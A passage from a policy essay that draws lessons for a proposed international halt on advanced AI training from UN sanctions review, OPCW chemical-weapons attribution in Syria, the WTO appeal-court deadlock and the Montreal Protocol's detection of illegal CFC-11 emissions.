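MIRI's drafts would authorise similar attacks as Protective Actions. If the United States bombed the warehouse, it would destroy the chips, but chips are easier to replace than an enrichment plant, and the owner might already have copied the model elsewhere. The host state could also respond by expelling inspectors from every declared data centre. An attacker would therefore need to be confident that the warehouse was the only hidden site, because without inspectors it could lose its best means of finding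 others.

### Kadi and the right to answer an accusation

A state accused at the Board can speak in its own defence, although the meetings are closed. The IAEA does not publish its annual report on how well states comply, though Findlay thinks it should. A person or company that the Security Council sanctions has had much less chance to reply.

In October 2001, a Security Council committee added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda. The committee had the same fifteen members as the Council, met in private and did not show him the evidence. The European Union then froze his assets, as the Council required, although no court had convicted him. To get off the list, he needed a government to take up his case and all fifteen members to agree.

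Kadi sued in the European courts. He lost in 2005, when the lower court held that it had almost no power to review a measure that only carried out a Security Council decision. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice overruled it. The judges accepted that they had no authority over the Council, but said they could review the European law that put its decision into effect. They found that this law had violated Kadi's rights to a hearing, to judicial protection and to his property. They left the freeze in place for three months so that officials could correct the violations.

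Officials sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons for his listing, invited his comments and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won in 2010. In July 2013 the Court of Justice upheld that judgment and ruled that, in future cases, at least one reason for a listing must have enough evidence behind it, and the authorities must produce that evidence if a court asks. If they want to keep some of it secret, the judges decide whether the secrecy is justified. The authorities had produced no evidence in Kadi's case.

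The European judges could do this because the Council has no police or bank regulators and relies on states to carry out its sanctions. This gives national and regional courts an unplanned check on the Council. It also complicates enforcement, because a state may have to disobey either the Council or its own judges. If many courts had followed the European example, countries would have applied the sanctions list differently.

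The Council responded in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews removal requests from people on the al-Qaeda list. The first, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, gathered information from governments, put the allegations to the person concerned and reported to the committee. She could not make recommendations at first, but since June 2011 the Ombudsperson has been able to recommend removal. The name then comes off after sixty days unless all fifteen members agree to keep it or one of them sends the case to the full Council. Like the snapback, this rule reverses the default, but in favour of the accused. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012 after such a review, eleven years after listing him.

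Most of the requests the Ombudspersons have completed have ended in removal, which suggests that the original process made many mistakes or kept people on the list long after the reasons for listing them had gone. But the Ombudsperson covers only the list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. People under sanctions over North Korea's or Iran's nuclear programmes can write to a different office, which passes their requests on to governments but cannot recommend removal with the same effect. The Ombudsperson also depends on states to share secret evidence. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, who held the post from 2018, resigned in 2021 and complained that he worked on a consultant's contract without real institutional independence.

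The hospital group whose computing centre the enforcers mistook for an illegal training site would want something like this procedure, but faster, because its chips would be worthless after eleven years. A sixty-day default in its favour could work if the chips stayed off during the review, so that a violator could not use the time to finish a training run. The reviewer would need technical staff and access to the inspectors' evidence, including any foreign intelligence. The states that supplied the intelligence might refuse, and enforcers who relied on it would then have to either return the chips or keep them on evidence that no independent person had seen.

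## Adjudicators blocked by a member: chemical weapons in Syria and the WTO Appellate Body

In the nuclear cases, the IAEA's Board eventually reached its verdicts, and most of the delay came afterwards at the Security Council. A member that dislikes a body's verdicts can also shut that body down. Russia did this in 2017 to the investigators who were identifying the users of chemical weapons in Syria, as did the United States in 2019 to the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Other states then rebuilt part of what they had lost, in different ways and with different success.

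### Whether, but not by whom

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 member states run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They meet every year as a Conference, elect 41 of them to an Executive Council, and employ a Technical Secretariat to carry out inspections. Syria joined in 2013 under Western pressure and said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations. The OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to the Associated Press article *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

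Reports of gas attacks continued after Syria joined, and in 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission. The mission could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but could not say who. It might conclude that a cylinder of chlorine had fallen on a town, but it could not blame the government, even though the rebels had no helicopters. This limit presumably made it easier for Syria to let the mission in.

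In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a second body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify who had used chemical weapons in incidents where the mission had found them. The mechanism, run by the OPCW and the UN, blamed the Syrian armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, the Syrian state for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, and the Islamic State group for two attacks, at Marea and Um-Housh. The OPCW's members listed all six findings in *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018).

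The mechanism could continue only if the Security Council renewed its mandate. On 24 October 2017, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out, Russia vetoed a one-year extension. It vetoed another on 16 November, and the next day it vetoed a thirty-day extension that twelve of the fifteen members supported. The mechanism then closed.

Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun. That was a real weakness in the report, though they had stayed away because the area was dangerous, and they had other evidence. But the complaint cannot fully explain the veto, which Russia cast before it had seen the report. The first findings against its ally Syria had not stopped Russia from agreeing to renew the mechanism in November 2016. One difference in 2017 was that the United States had already fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in response to the Khan Shaykhun attack.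 A finding against Syria would have made the missile strike look better justified.

### A vote outside the Security Council

Eleven states, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, then asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference, where nobody has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the Conference decided that the Secretariat should itself identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, gives the vote as 82 to 24 with 26 abstentions.

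The decision needed a two-thirds majority, according to Newstalk's *Russia has compared the global chemical weapons watchdog to a sinking ship* (2018). The Convention does not count abstentions, so supporters had 77% of the votes. If abstentions had counted, supporters would have had 62%, and the proposal would have failed. Another 61 members neither voted nor formally abstained. The drafters of a halt would be wise to settle how to count members who abstain or don't vote before anyone knows which case the rule will decide.

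Russia argued that only the Security Council can take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is an important part of that power. Iran said the Convention gave neither the Director-General nor the Secretariat any right to attribute attacks. Syria called the decision "politicized" and said its sponsors had used threats. The opponents thought members would have to amend the Convention to create a power to attribute attacks. A single negative vote defeats an amendment, so Syria could have blocked it alone.

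The supporters relied on Article VIII, under which the Conference oversees the Convention and reviews members' compliance. Their reading seems better, because using a chemical weapon is the most serious breach a member can commit, and the Conference can hardly review it without learning who did it. Naming the user is also not a coercive measure in itself.

Russia was right, however, that attribution often leads to coercion. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites. OPCW inspectors had not yet reached Douma, and no international body had the job of naming the attacker. Closing the joint mechanism had left the three governments to judge the evidence themselves and had not prevented them from using force.

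Opponents of the new power next tried to limit its funding. In October, 27 members of the Executive Council voted for the 2019 budget, 5 voted against and 8 abstained. Approval needed two thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes, so the budget failed by one vote. The Conference passed it the next month by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. The Moscow Times (2018) noted that members had never had to vote on a budget there. The Conference also rejected, by 82 votes to 30, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a working group to review how the Secretariat would use its new power.

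There was also cruder interference. On 13 April 2018, Dutch intelligence officers caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi traffic, and expelled them. The OPCW found no sign that it had lost any information. An inspectorate for a halt should expect similar spying, because it would hold details of training methods that are worth much more.

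### Five findings and one penalty

The Secretariat's Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019 and has published five reports.

| Attack | Weapon and known harm | Named as responsible | Finding published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin twice and chlorine once; at least 106 people affected | Syrian air force | April 2020 |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine; at least 12 people affected | Syrian air force | April 2021 |
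| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine; 43 people killed | Syrian air force | January 2023 |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | February 2024 |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine; 35 people injured and dozens more affected | Syrian air force | January 2026 |

The details of the first three come from Al-Bab (2020), Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021) and OPCW (2023). Assad's government denied everything and called the Saraqib finding "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. The Marea report is some evidence against the charge of bias, because in it the team blamed one of the government's enemies.

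The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court would require. For Kafr Zeita, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples, and considered whether someone had staged the scene, according to OPCW (2026). But it cannot compel anyone to give evidence, and it stresses that it is "not a judicial body". The team establishes facts. The Executive Council and the Conference decide whether a member has broken the Convention, and courts elsewhere may try individuals.

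The OPCW's members therefore moved attribution into the Secretariat but kept the job of judging states for themselves. Since June 2025, one Secretariat office has coordinated both fact-finding and attribution, according to Abdulghany (2026), in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights in the Organisation*. The attribution team therefore doesn't have to collect the fact-finding team's evidence again, but a mistake about what happened is more likely to carry over into the finding about who did it.

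The first report led to the only penalty. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, disclose its remaining chemical weapons and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the Council or hold office in the organisation. The OPCW had never done this to a member before.

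This was a mild penalty for using nerve gas. Syria still had to obey the Convention and could still attend meetings. The Conference could have asked the Security Council for a harsher penalty, but Russia would have been ready to veto it. Moving attribution to the OPCW had only stopped Russia from using its veto to keep the attacker from being named.

### What the inspectors found after Assad fell

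Syria did not cooperate with the attribution team until Bashar al-Assad fled the country in December 2024. In *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the OPCW's Executive Council called the period before that "more than 11 years of obstruction". The new government let inspectors into sites they had never been able to enter and gave them more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that it had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. In August its inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first time since 2014 that they had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria.

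So the inspectors had been right to doubt Syria's original declaration. It is much harder to credit their reports, or the suspension, with getting Syria to correct it. Assad ignored both for years, and the weapons came to light because he lost a war. The reports did preserve evidence that prosecutors may use. They may also have given the new government, which wanted to recover Syria's standing, a reason to cooperate.

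The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, by consensus and with 67 states sponsoring the decision. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the OPCW cited a "change in circumstances". The 2021 terms required Syria to complete all the measures demanded of it first. The Conference had bypassed that requirement in November 2025 by letting the Council decide based on progress alone, and the members added in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) that the decision set no precedent. Abdulghany points out that nineteen of the twenty-six issues the Secretariat had raised were still open at the end of June.

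This was sensible for a government that was opening its archives. But the disclaimer may not stop the next suspended member from asking for the same treatment. A halt would face this problem whenever a new government inherited its predecessor's hidden chips. If the rules keep punishing the new government until it has accounted for every chip, it has less reason to start looking.

### Challenge inspections

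Article IX of the Convention has always let any member demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory to look for hidden weapons. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within twelve hours, three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. That takes 31 of the 41 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if eleven members decline to oppose it. The accusing and accused members may not vote.

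Under this rule, unlike the one in MIRI's November draft, China would have had no vote on the warehouse with two thousand chips. To block the American request, it would have needed 31 other governments to call the request frivolous.

The accused state still has some protection. It gets at least twelve hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can then negotiate how much they see, a practice called managed access, and may cover equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. But within 108 hours of their arrival, it must let them inside the perimeter they asked for. Together, the notice and the negotiation can take five days, which would leave very little time to catch a six-day training run. The delay matters less for chemical weapons, because residues can stay on walls and metal for years, whereas the owner of a computer can wipe it in an afternoon.

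No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection, although the Convention came into force in 1997 and governments have often accused one another of cheating. Several risks probably deter them. The accuser has to say what it suspects and where, which may expose a spy. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared, even if it moved the evidence during those five days. The accused may also respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser's military laboratories.

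Governments have usually taken a less confrontational route. After Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to confirm what the substance was but did not demand an inspection in Russia. In Syria, a special decision of 2013 already let inspectors ask to see suspected sites. The most pressing dispute there was also about who had dropped a weapon, which a factory visit might not have settled. When inspectors tried to reach the town of Kafr Zeita in May 2014, their convoy came under attack.

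The unused rule may have deterred some violations, though nobody can tell how many. The longer it goes unused, the more hostile the first request will seem. Choosing some of a halt's short-notice inspections by lot could partly avoid this problem. Every large state would then receive a few each year, and a visit would not necessarily imply an accusation.

### How the United States emptied the appeal court

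The WTO, which administers the main rules of world trade, has no inspectors. A government that thinks another has broken the rules brings a complaint. If talks fail, a panel of independent experts hears the case, and until 2019 the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body. Enforcement was separate from adjudication and was left to the injured party. If the loser did not comply, the WTO could authorise the winner to retaliate, usually by raising its own tariffs.

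The WTO's founders tried to prevent any one country from blocking a ruling. Under the older trade rules, the losing country could do so by refusing its consent. Since 1995, adoption has been automatic unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject the ruling. The same rule applies when a complainant asks for a panel a second time. In November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs of 25% and 12.5%, which delays the case briefly but cannot stop it from going ahead.

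The appointment of judges did not have the same protection. The Appellate Body had seven members, who served four-year terms renewable once, and three of them heard each appeal. Every appointment needed consensus, so a government that could not block a ruling could still block the replacement of the judges who made it.

The United States blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and from 2017 it refused to let the WTO start choosing new judges. Judges left as their terms ended, and by late 2018 only three remained. Two of their terms ended on 10 December 2019, which left one judge and no quorum. The last judge left in November 2020. The United States disabled the Appellate Body this way without having to vote against a ruling. It took about two and a half years, a short time compared with the decades a halt might have to last.

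American officials say that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that were not in the agreements. In October 2026 they listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). They also complain that judges kept working on cases after their terms had ended, repeatedly missed the 90-day limit for appeals, and treated earlier rulings as binding precedent. The Korean journalist 도 thinks the United States really objects because many rulings restricted the measures it uses to protect its industries (*이러려고 7년을 막았나…美 반대로 전원공석인 WTO 상소기구, 슈퍼301조 발동시 제동장치 없어*).

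Both explanations can be true, and the complaint about overreach deserves an answer. The founders' rule that stopped a losing country from blocking rulings protected the Appellate Body against deadlock, but it also made the body less accountable because its judges were very hard to correct. Rejecting a ruling required the vote of the country that had won, which would never vote against its own victory. WTO members could in theory overrule an interpretation by a three-quarters majority, but they have never done so. A country that thought the judges were making law had almost no lawful way to respond except through appointments.

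The complaint about delay is weaker, because an appeal court with empty seats works more slowly. Other members reply that they have a legal duty to fill vacancies as they arise, and that reform talks are no reason to leave the court empty. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start choosing judges, and the United States again refused. The reform talks have not produced an alternative. A two-day meeting of the WTO's General Council in October ended without a concrete decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

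### Appeals into the void

A country that loses before a WTO panel can still appeal, although there is nobody to hear the appeal. Once it does, the ruling has no legal force until the Appellate Body deals with the case. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". In September 2026 the head of the WTO's legal division said there had been 25 such appeals, apparently since 2019, including four in the past year (Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026)).

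The United States has used this gap itself. In September 2020 a panel ruled that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases, and kept the tariffs, which outlasted the administration that had imposed them. Other countries have followed its example. In December 2022 Indonesia, which had not created the gap, appealed after losing a case to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore. If Brazil wins its new case, the United States will be able to appeal in the same way again.

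In 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil and others set up a substitute for the Appellate Body among themselves, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules lets two members settle a case by arbitration if both agree, and the MPIA's members agreed in advance to use it for appeals against one another. Three arbitrators hear each appeal, drawn from a pool of ten that the members chose. Because the arrangement relies on the consent of its members, the United States, which has not joined, has no say in who the arbitrators are.

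By March 2026 the MPIA had 61 of the WTO's 166 members but had decided only two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The WTO's Director-General argued that the number of appeals was the wrong measure, since MPIA members also promise not to appeal into the void. This is reasonable, because a government that expects a real appeal may settle or accept the panel's ruling. In the previous two years, members had adopted five panel reports without an appeal and resolved eight other disputes themselves.

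They had also brought 22 new disputes in that time, or eleven a year, compared with more than twenty a year between 1995 and 2019. The missing appeal court is probably one reason for the fall, although governments may also have become less interested in trade law. Brazil belongs to the MPIA but cannot use it against the United States, which has not joined.

### Why one majority could act and the other could not

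Attribution at the OPCW passed in 2018 with the votes of 82 governments, 42% of its members, because the Convention allows the Conference to decide by two-thirds of the votes cast when it cannot reach consensus. Restoring the Appellate Body has wider support, from 132 governments that make up 80% of the WTO's members, but they have failed 102 times because appointments need consensus. They could only build a substitute for those who chose to join.

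The difference between these repairs matters for a halt. The OPCW's new investigators could make findings against Syria even though Syria had voted against them. An MPIA for AI could settle a dispute between Brazil and France over an undeclared data centre, but a country that meant to break the halt would not join. A voluntary tribunal works for trade because any two members gain from settling their disputes even if other countries stay out, but a halt has to be nearly universal.

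The OPCW's members could give investigators a new job by majority vote because the job was only to gather and publish facts. If the Conference had voted to send inspectors into Syria by force, Syria could have refused, and its ally would still have protected it in the Security Council.

The OPCW lost time, among other things, when the joint mechanism closed in November 2017. The mechanism's replacement published nothing until April 2020, and the attacks on Saraqib and Douma happened in between. No one can know whether a working mechanism would have deterred them, and Syria had used chemical weapons while the joint mechanism existed. But the replacement's five reports came out between three and nine years after the attacks they investigated, while the joint mechanism had reported on Khan Shaykhun in less than seven months.

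OPCW members also came to agree much less often. In November 2018, even the UN's routine annual resolution on the Convention, usually approved by consensus, went to a committee vote and passed by 148 to 7 with 23 abstentions, according to CBW Events. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council by a single vote in 2023 and failed again to win one in November 2026, with only 46 votes (TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026)). Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero) praises the Council's unanimous support for the 2027 budget, but unanimity is easier to reach now that Russia, the main dissenter, has no seat.

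Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, objects that a bloc of states with the same military interests now holds more than a third of the Council's seats and can change the Convention "as it wishes", according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026). He overstates the bloc's power, because a third of the seats is enough to block a decision on a matter of substance but not to pass one. His underlying worry about always being outvoted, which Gromyko shared in 1946, is harder to dismiss. Britain blames Russia for the use of toxic chemicals in Ukraine and now wants the OPCW to identify who is responsible. The OPCW may well be able to do so, but Russia is unlikely to help the investigators or accept their findings.

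At the WTO, countries too small to retaliate effectively probably lost the most. The old system gave them a final ruling against a large economy, which could embarrass its government and strengthen its domestic critics even when a small country's tariffs would have had little effect. Now a large economy outside the MPIA can suspend the ruling by filing an appeal.

Better rules for appointing judges could prevent this kind of blockage. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council elect the judges of the International Court of Justice by majority, and the veto does not apply. Judges stay in office until they are replaced, so states cannot leave the Court without judges by boycotting elections. A halt tribunal could copy both rules, but it would also need some way for members to overrule a bad interpretation without removing the judges. These rules would not stop a powerful state from rejecting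 the tribunal's authority. The United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, during a case that Nicaragua had brought against it, and ignored the judgment when Nicaragua won.

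## The Montreal Protocol: independent monitors and the illegal CFC-11 emissions

The investigators in Syria and the trade judges in Geneva could work only as long as powerful members let them. Scientists who measure the air need much less permission. In 2018 they reported that someone was making large amounts of CFC-11, a gas banned under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. By the end of 2019 emissions of the gas had fallen back to about their earlier level.

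The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, carry chlorine up to the layer, where it destroys ozone. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol and later banned them, with extra time for developing countries. The treaty now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

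### Who polices the ban

Each government reports every year how much of each controlled substance it produced, imported and exported. By the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had reported their figures for 2024, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). That is an excellent record, but governments supply the figures themselves, and a secret factory will not appear in them.

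Under the procedure in UNEP's *Annex II* (1998), the treaty's secretariat or any party can raise a suspected breach. The case then goes to the Implementation Committee, ten parties that the others elect for two years. The committee tries to establish the facts and find an "amicable solution". It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. A party under suspicion may speak to the committee but may not help write the recommendation about itself, even if it is a committee member. The committee can only recommend action to the Meeting of the Parties, an annual conference that every party may attend, which makes the decision.

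The protocol's procedure for handling non-compliance is slow. When one party complains about another, the accused party has three months or more to reply. The secretariat may take six months to pass the papers to the Implementation Committee, which normally meets twice a year and must finish its report six weeks before the Meeting of the Parties.

The parties' list of possible measures runs from help to formal cautions to the suspension of rights under the treaty. They first suspended a country's rights in November 2025, when they halted North Korea's trade with other parties in HCFCs, the less harmful gases that replaced many CFCs. North Korea had repeatedly exceeded its limits and ignored warnings from three earlier meetings.

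The Meeting can also tighten the timetable for a substance the treaty already covers. Such an adjustment binds every party without ratification. If the parties can't reach consensus, the adjustment needs two thirds of the votes, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, so no single state has a veto. The parties to a halt could lower the limit on training runs in the same way, whereas under MIRI's November draft either the United States or China could block the change.

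Three expert panels advise the parties on the atmosphere, on the effects of ozone loss, and on technology and economics. The technology panel alone has over 150 members, who work unpaid and write up to 18 reports a year. The panels do not rule on whether a country has broken the treaty.

Two other arrangements gave governments a reason to join. Since 1990 a Multilateral Fund has paid developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals, and in 2023 the parties agreed to give it nearly $1 billion for the next three years. The treaty also forbids its parties to trade CFCs with states outside it, unless those states can show that they comply with its limits. A country that stayed out would have missed out on the money and lost most of its suppliers. But these incentives do less to restrain a company that cheats inside a country that has already joined.

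### A gas that should have been disappearing

CFC-11 was once a common gas for blowing bubbles into insulating foam. Governments had to end production by 2010, and from 2006 they reported almost no production. Old foam and equipment still leak the gas, and in 2008 they held about 1.4 million tonnes of it. Scientists expected emissions to decline slowly as this "bank" emptied.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measures CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the gas's concentration had fallen by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only about 1.0 a year between 2015 and 2017. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, they estimated that emissions had risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an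 increase of 13,000 tonnes (25%), with a margin of about 5,000 tonnes either way.

Two other measurements pointed to a new source. CFC-11 is emitted mostly in the northern hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between the hemispheres had grown by half. After 2012, autumn air samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii that were high in CFC-11 also started to be high in other industrial gases. The team traced the winds backwards and found that the polluted air had come from eastern Asia.

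One innocent explanation was that changes in high-altitude winds had slowed the removal of the gas. That question was still open when Montzka presented the anomaly at conferences in 2016. His team then tested it with more detailed models and found that the winds might account for as much as half of the apparent increase, but not all of it. With constant emissions, the models never reproduced the growing difference between north and south. The demolition of old buildings could not easily explain the data either, because the bank would have had to leak at twice its earlier rate. Montzka and his colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

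### From the air to the factories

Two months after the paper came out in May 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a British campaign group, said it had found the users of the CFC-11. *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions* (Hays, 2018) reported that EIA's evidence came from conversations with traders and 18 Chinese foam factories. Conversations are weak evidence for a quantity, but these agreed with measurements made independently of EIA. The treaty's technology panel also judged new production the most likely explanation, though it did not say who was responsible (Dialogue Earth's *Ozone depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*).

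Air samples from Hawaii cannot show which part of Asia a gas comes from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses measurements from stations on two islands much closer to China, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. It estimates that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei. Local officials in these provinces had disabled air quality monitors to protect their industries, but they had no control over the station in South Korea.

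China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to build a monitoring network and raise the penalties for making the gas, according to HVACR News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. The authorities also closed some illegal plants. In November 2018, the parties had told the treaty's institutions to investigate (Battesti, 2018). A year later, the parties received UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the secretariat circulated exactly as the Chinese government wrote it.

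Atmospheric measurements provided a check on that account. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in a year, to about their 2008–2012 level. NOAA's stations and a separate research network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), both recorded the drop. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of it, with a wide margin of error.

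| Step | Who took it | Could the Chinese government have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the rise | NOAA scientists | No |
| Finding users of the gas | Campaigners and journalists | Partly, by keeping them out |
| Locating the emissions | Stations in South Korea and Japan | No |
| Judging the likely cause | The treaty's expert panels | Not by itself |
| Deciding how the treaty should respond | The Meeting of the Parties | Probably, because it nearly always acts by consensus |
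| Closing factories | Chinese authorities | Yes |
| Checking that emissions had fallen | NOAA and AGAGE | No |

### How much the exposure achieved

CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado that took part in the work, called this the first known substantive violation of the treaty. Montzka thought the treaty had apparently passed a major test. The 2021 paper attributes the decline in emissions to stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere. That is probably right, but exposure may not explain all of the decline. In eastern China, emissions of two other gases associated with making CFC-11 fell one or two years before CFC-11 emissions did, so production there probably declined during 2017 and 2018. Some of that decline may have come before anyone published anything about the emissions. The Chinese government was already sending pollution inspectors to the same provinces, and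 they may have shut some of the plants.

The violation stopped, or nearly stopped, without outsiders learning who had made most of the gas. Chinese inspectors found only a small amount of production compared with what the measurements implied. Montzka and his colleagues estimated in 2021 that unreported production had averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. Most of it probably went into foam that will leak for decades, adding between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank of CFC-11 held in existing products. Nobody has identified the source of the rest of the global increase, and EIA (2021) complained that the exact scale of the emissions was still unknown.

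The parties did not suspend any of China's trading rights. They had less reason to, since the Chinese government was acting against the factories and many Chinese companies had switched chemicals with help from the Multilateral Fund (NRDC's *Chilling News*). A government that wants such cooperation to continue has a reason to police its own foam makers.

### A second gap that nobody has closed

The same methods have worked less well for HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that, tonne for tonne, warms the planet 14,800 times as much as carbon dioxide over a century. Factories produce it as a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Since about 2015 the air has contained much more of it than governments' reports can explain. In 2023 the unexplained part was 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes, equivalent to roughly 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The treaty's scientists traced 30 to 50% of it to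 eastern China.

At the meeting in November 2025, one delegation proposed asking the panels for more detail on eastern China. Others objected to naming a region, and the parties removed the reference, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. The Chinese delegates said they were working with researchers to find the source. They also asked, fairly, why other countries were not investigating their own emissions and why the United States was late in publishing its figures, though neither question explains the measurements.

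The difference between the two cases may lie in the rules. Any new CFC-11 for foam was illegal, so there was little left to dispute once the scientists had ruled out the bank. HFC-23 forms in lawful factories, and the dispute is over how much they capture and destroy. Money may also matter, since a UN scheme paid factories to destroy the gas until that market ended in 2015, just when the gap appeared, although the technology panel says any link is speculative. The monitors have been equally independent in both cases, but independence does not help much if the government concerned cannot find the source or does not want to.

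### Many monitors, one rule, one enforcer

Monitoring of CFC-11 was polycentric, much as Ostrom's theory recommends. NOAA could act without waiting for the Implementation Committee, and EIA could act without waiting for NOAA to name a country. The two measuring networks used different instruments at different sites, so if one had made a mistake or lost its funding, the other might still have caught the violation. If the parties had relied only on official reports, they might never have learned of it.

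The overlap was smaller at the next stage. Montzka, Rigby and Sunyoung Park, a leading author of the study of eastern China, also helped write the *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) for the treaty's scientific panel. The parties got advice from the people who understood the evidence best, but the panel was not a wholly independent check on these scientists' work. Chinese scientists also took part, which made the result harder to dismiss as an American accusation.

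Coverage is also uneven. Rigby's team could locate emissions in eastern China because two neighbouring countries had stations downwind. Other regions have no stations, which is one reason part of the CFC-11 rise has no known source. The parties have identified ten possible sites for new stations. In 2025 they set aside $100,000 to continue studying the sites, but only where the countries concerned agree to take part. A government with something to hide can decline, so its emissions may again have to be detected from a neighbouring country.

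Unlike monitoring, rule-setting and enforcement were not polycentric. Everyone used the same definition of a violation, without which the measurements would have shown a change in the atmosphere but not a breach. Enforcers did not compete either. Foreign governments could have restricted trade with China, but only the Chinese authorities could close a factory in Shandong. The case therefore supports having many monitors under one set of rules, but it offers no evidence for dividing enforcement among coalitions.

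Monitors outside the treaty also kept working regardless of disputes within it. At the end of the 2025 meeting, Czechia and Russia disagreed over who should hold Eastern Europe's seat on the Implementation Committee. The meeting closed with five of the committee's ten places unfilled, and the parties filled them only the following July, with Azerbaijan in the disputed seat (UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026)). A similar dispute left the WTO's appeal court with no judges. A longer dispute over the Implementation Committee could have stopped it from judging cases, but monitors could still have measured the air.

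### Why a halt on AI would be harder

Foam makers could use other gases, which were affordable enough for whole countries to give up CFC-11, although some factories still preferred it. No government needed the gas to keep up with a rival. China lost little it valued by closing the illegal plants, and doing so protected its reputation. Advanced AI has no such substitute, because a state that wants the most capable system will not accept a less capable one. The Chinese authorities might treat a cloud company with two thousand undeclared chips as they treated the foam makers, but they would be less likely to treat a secret project of their own that way.

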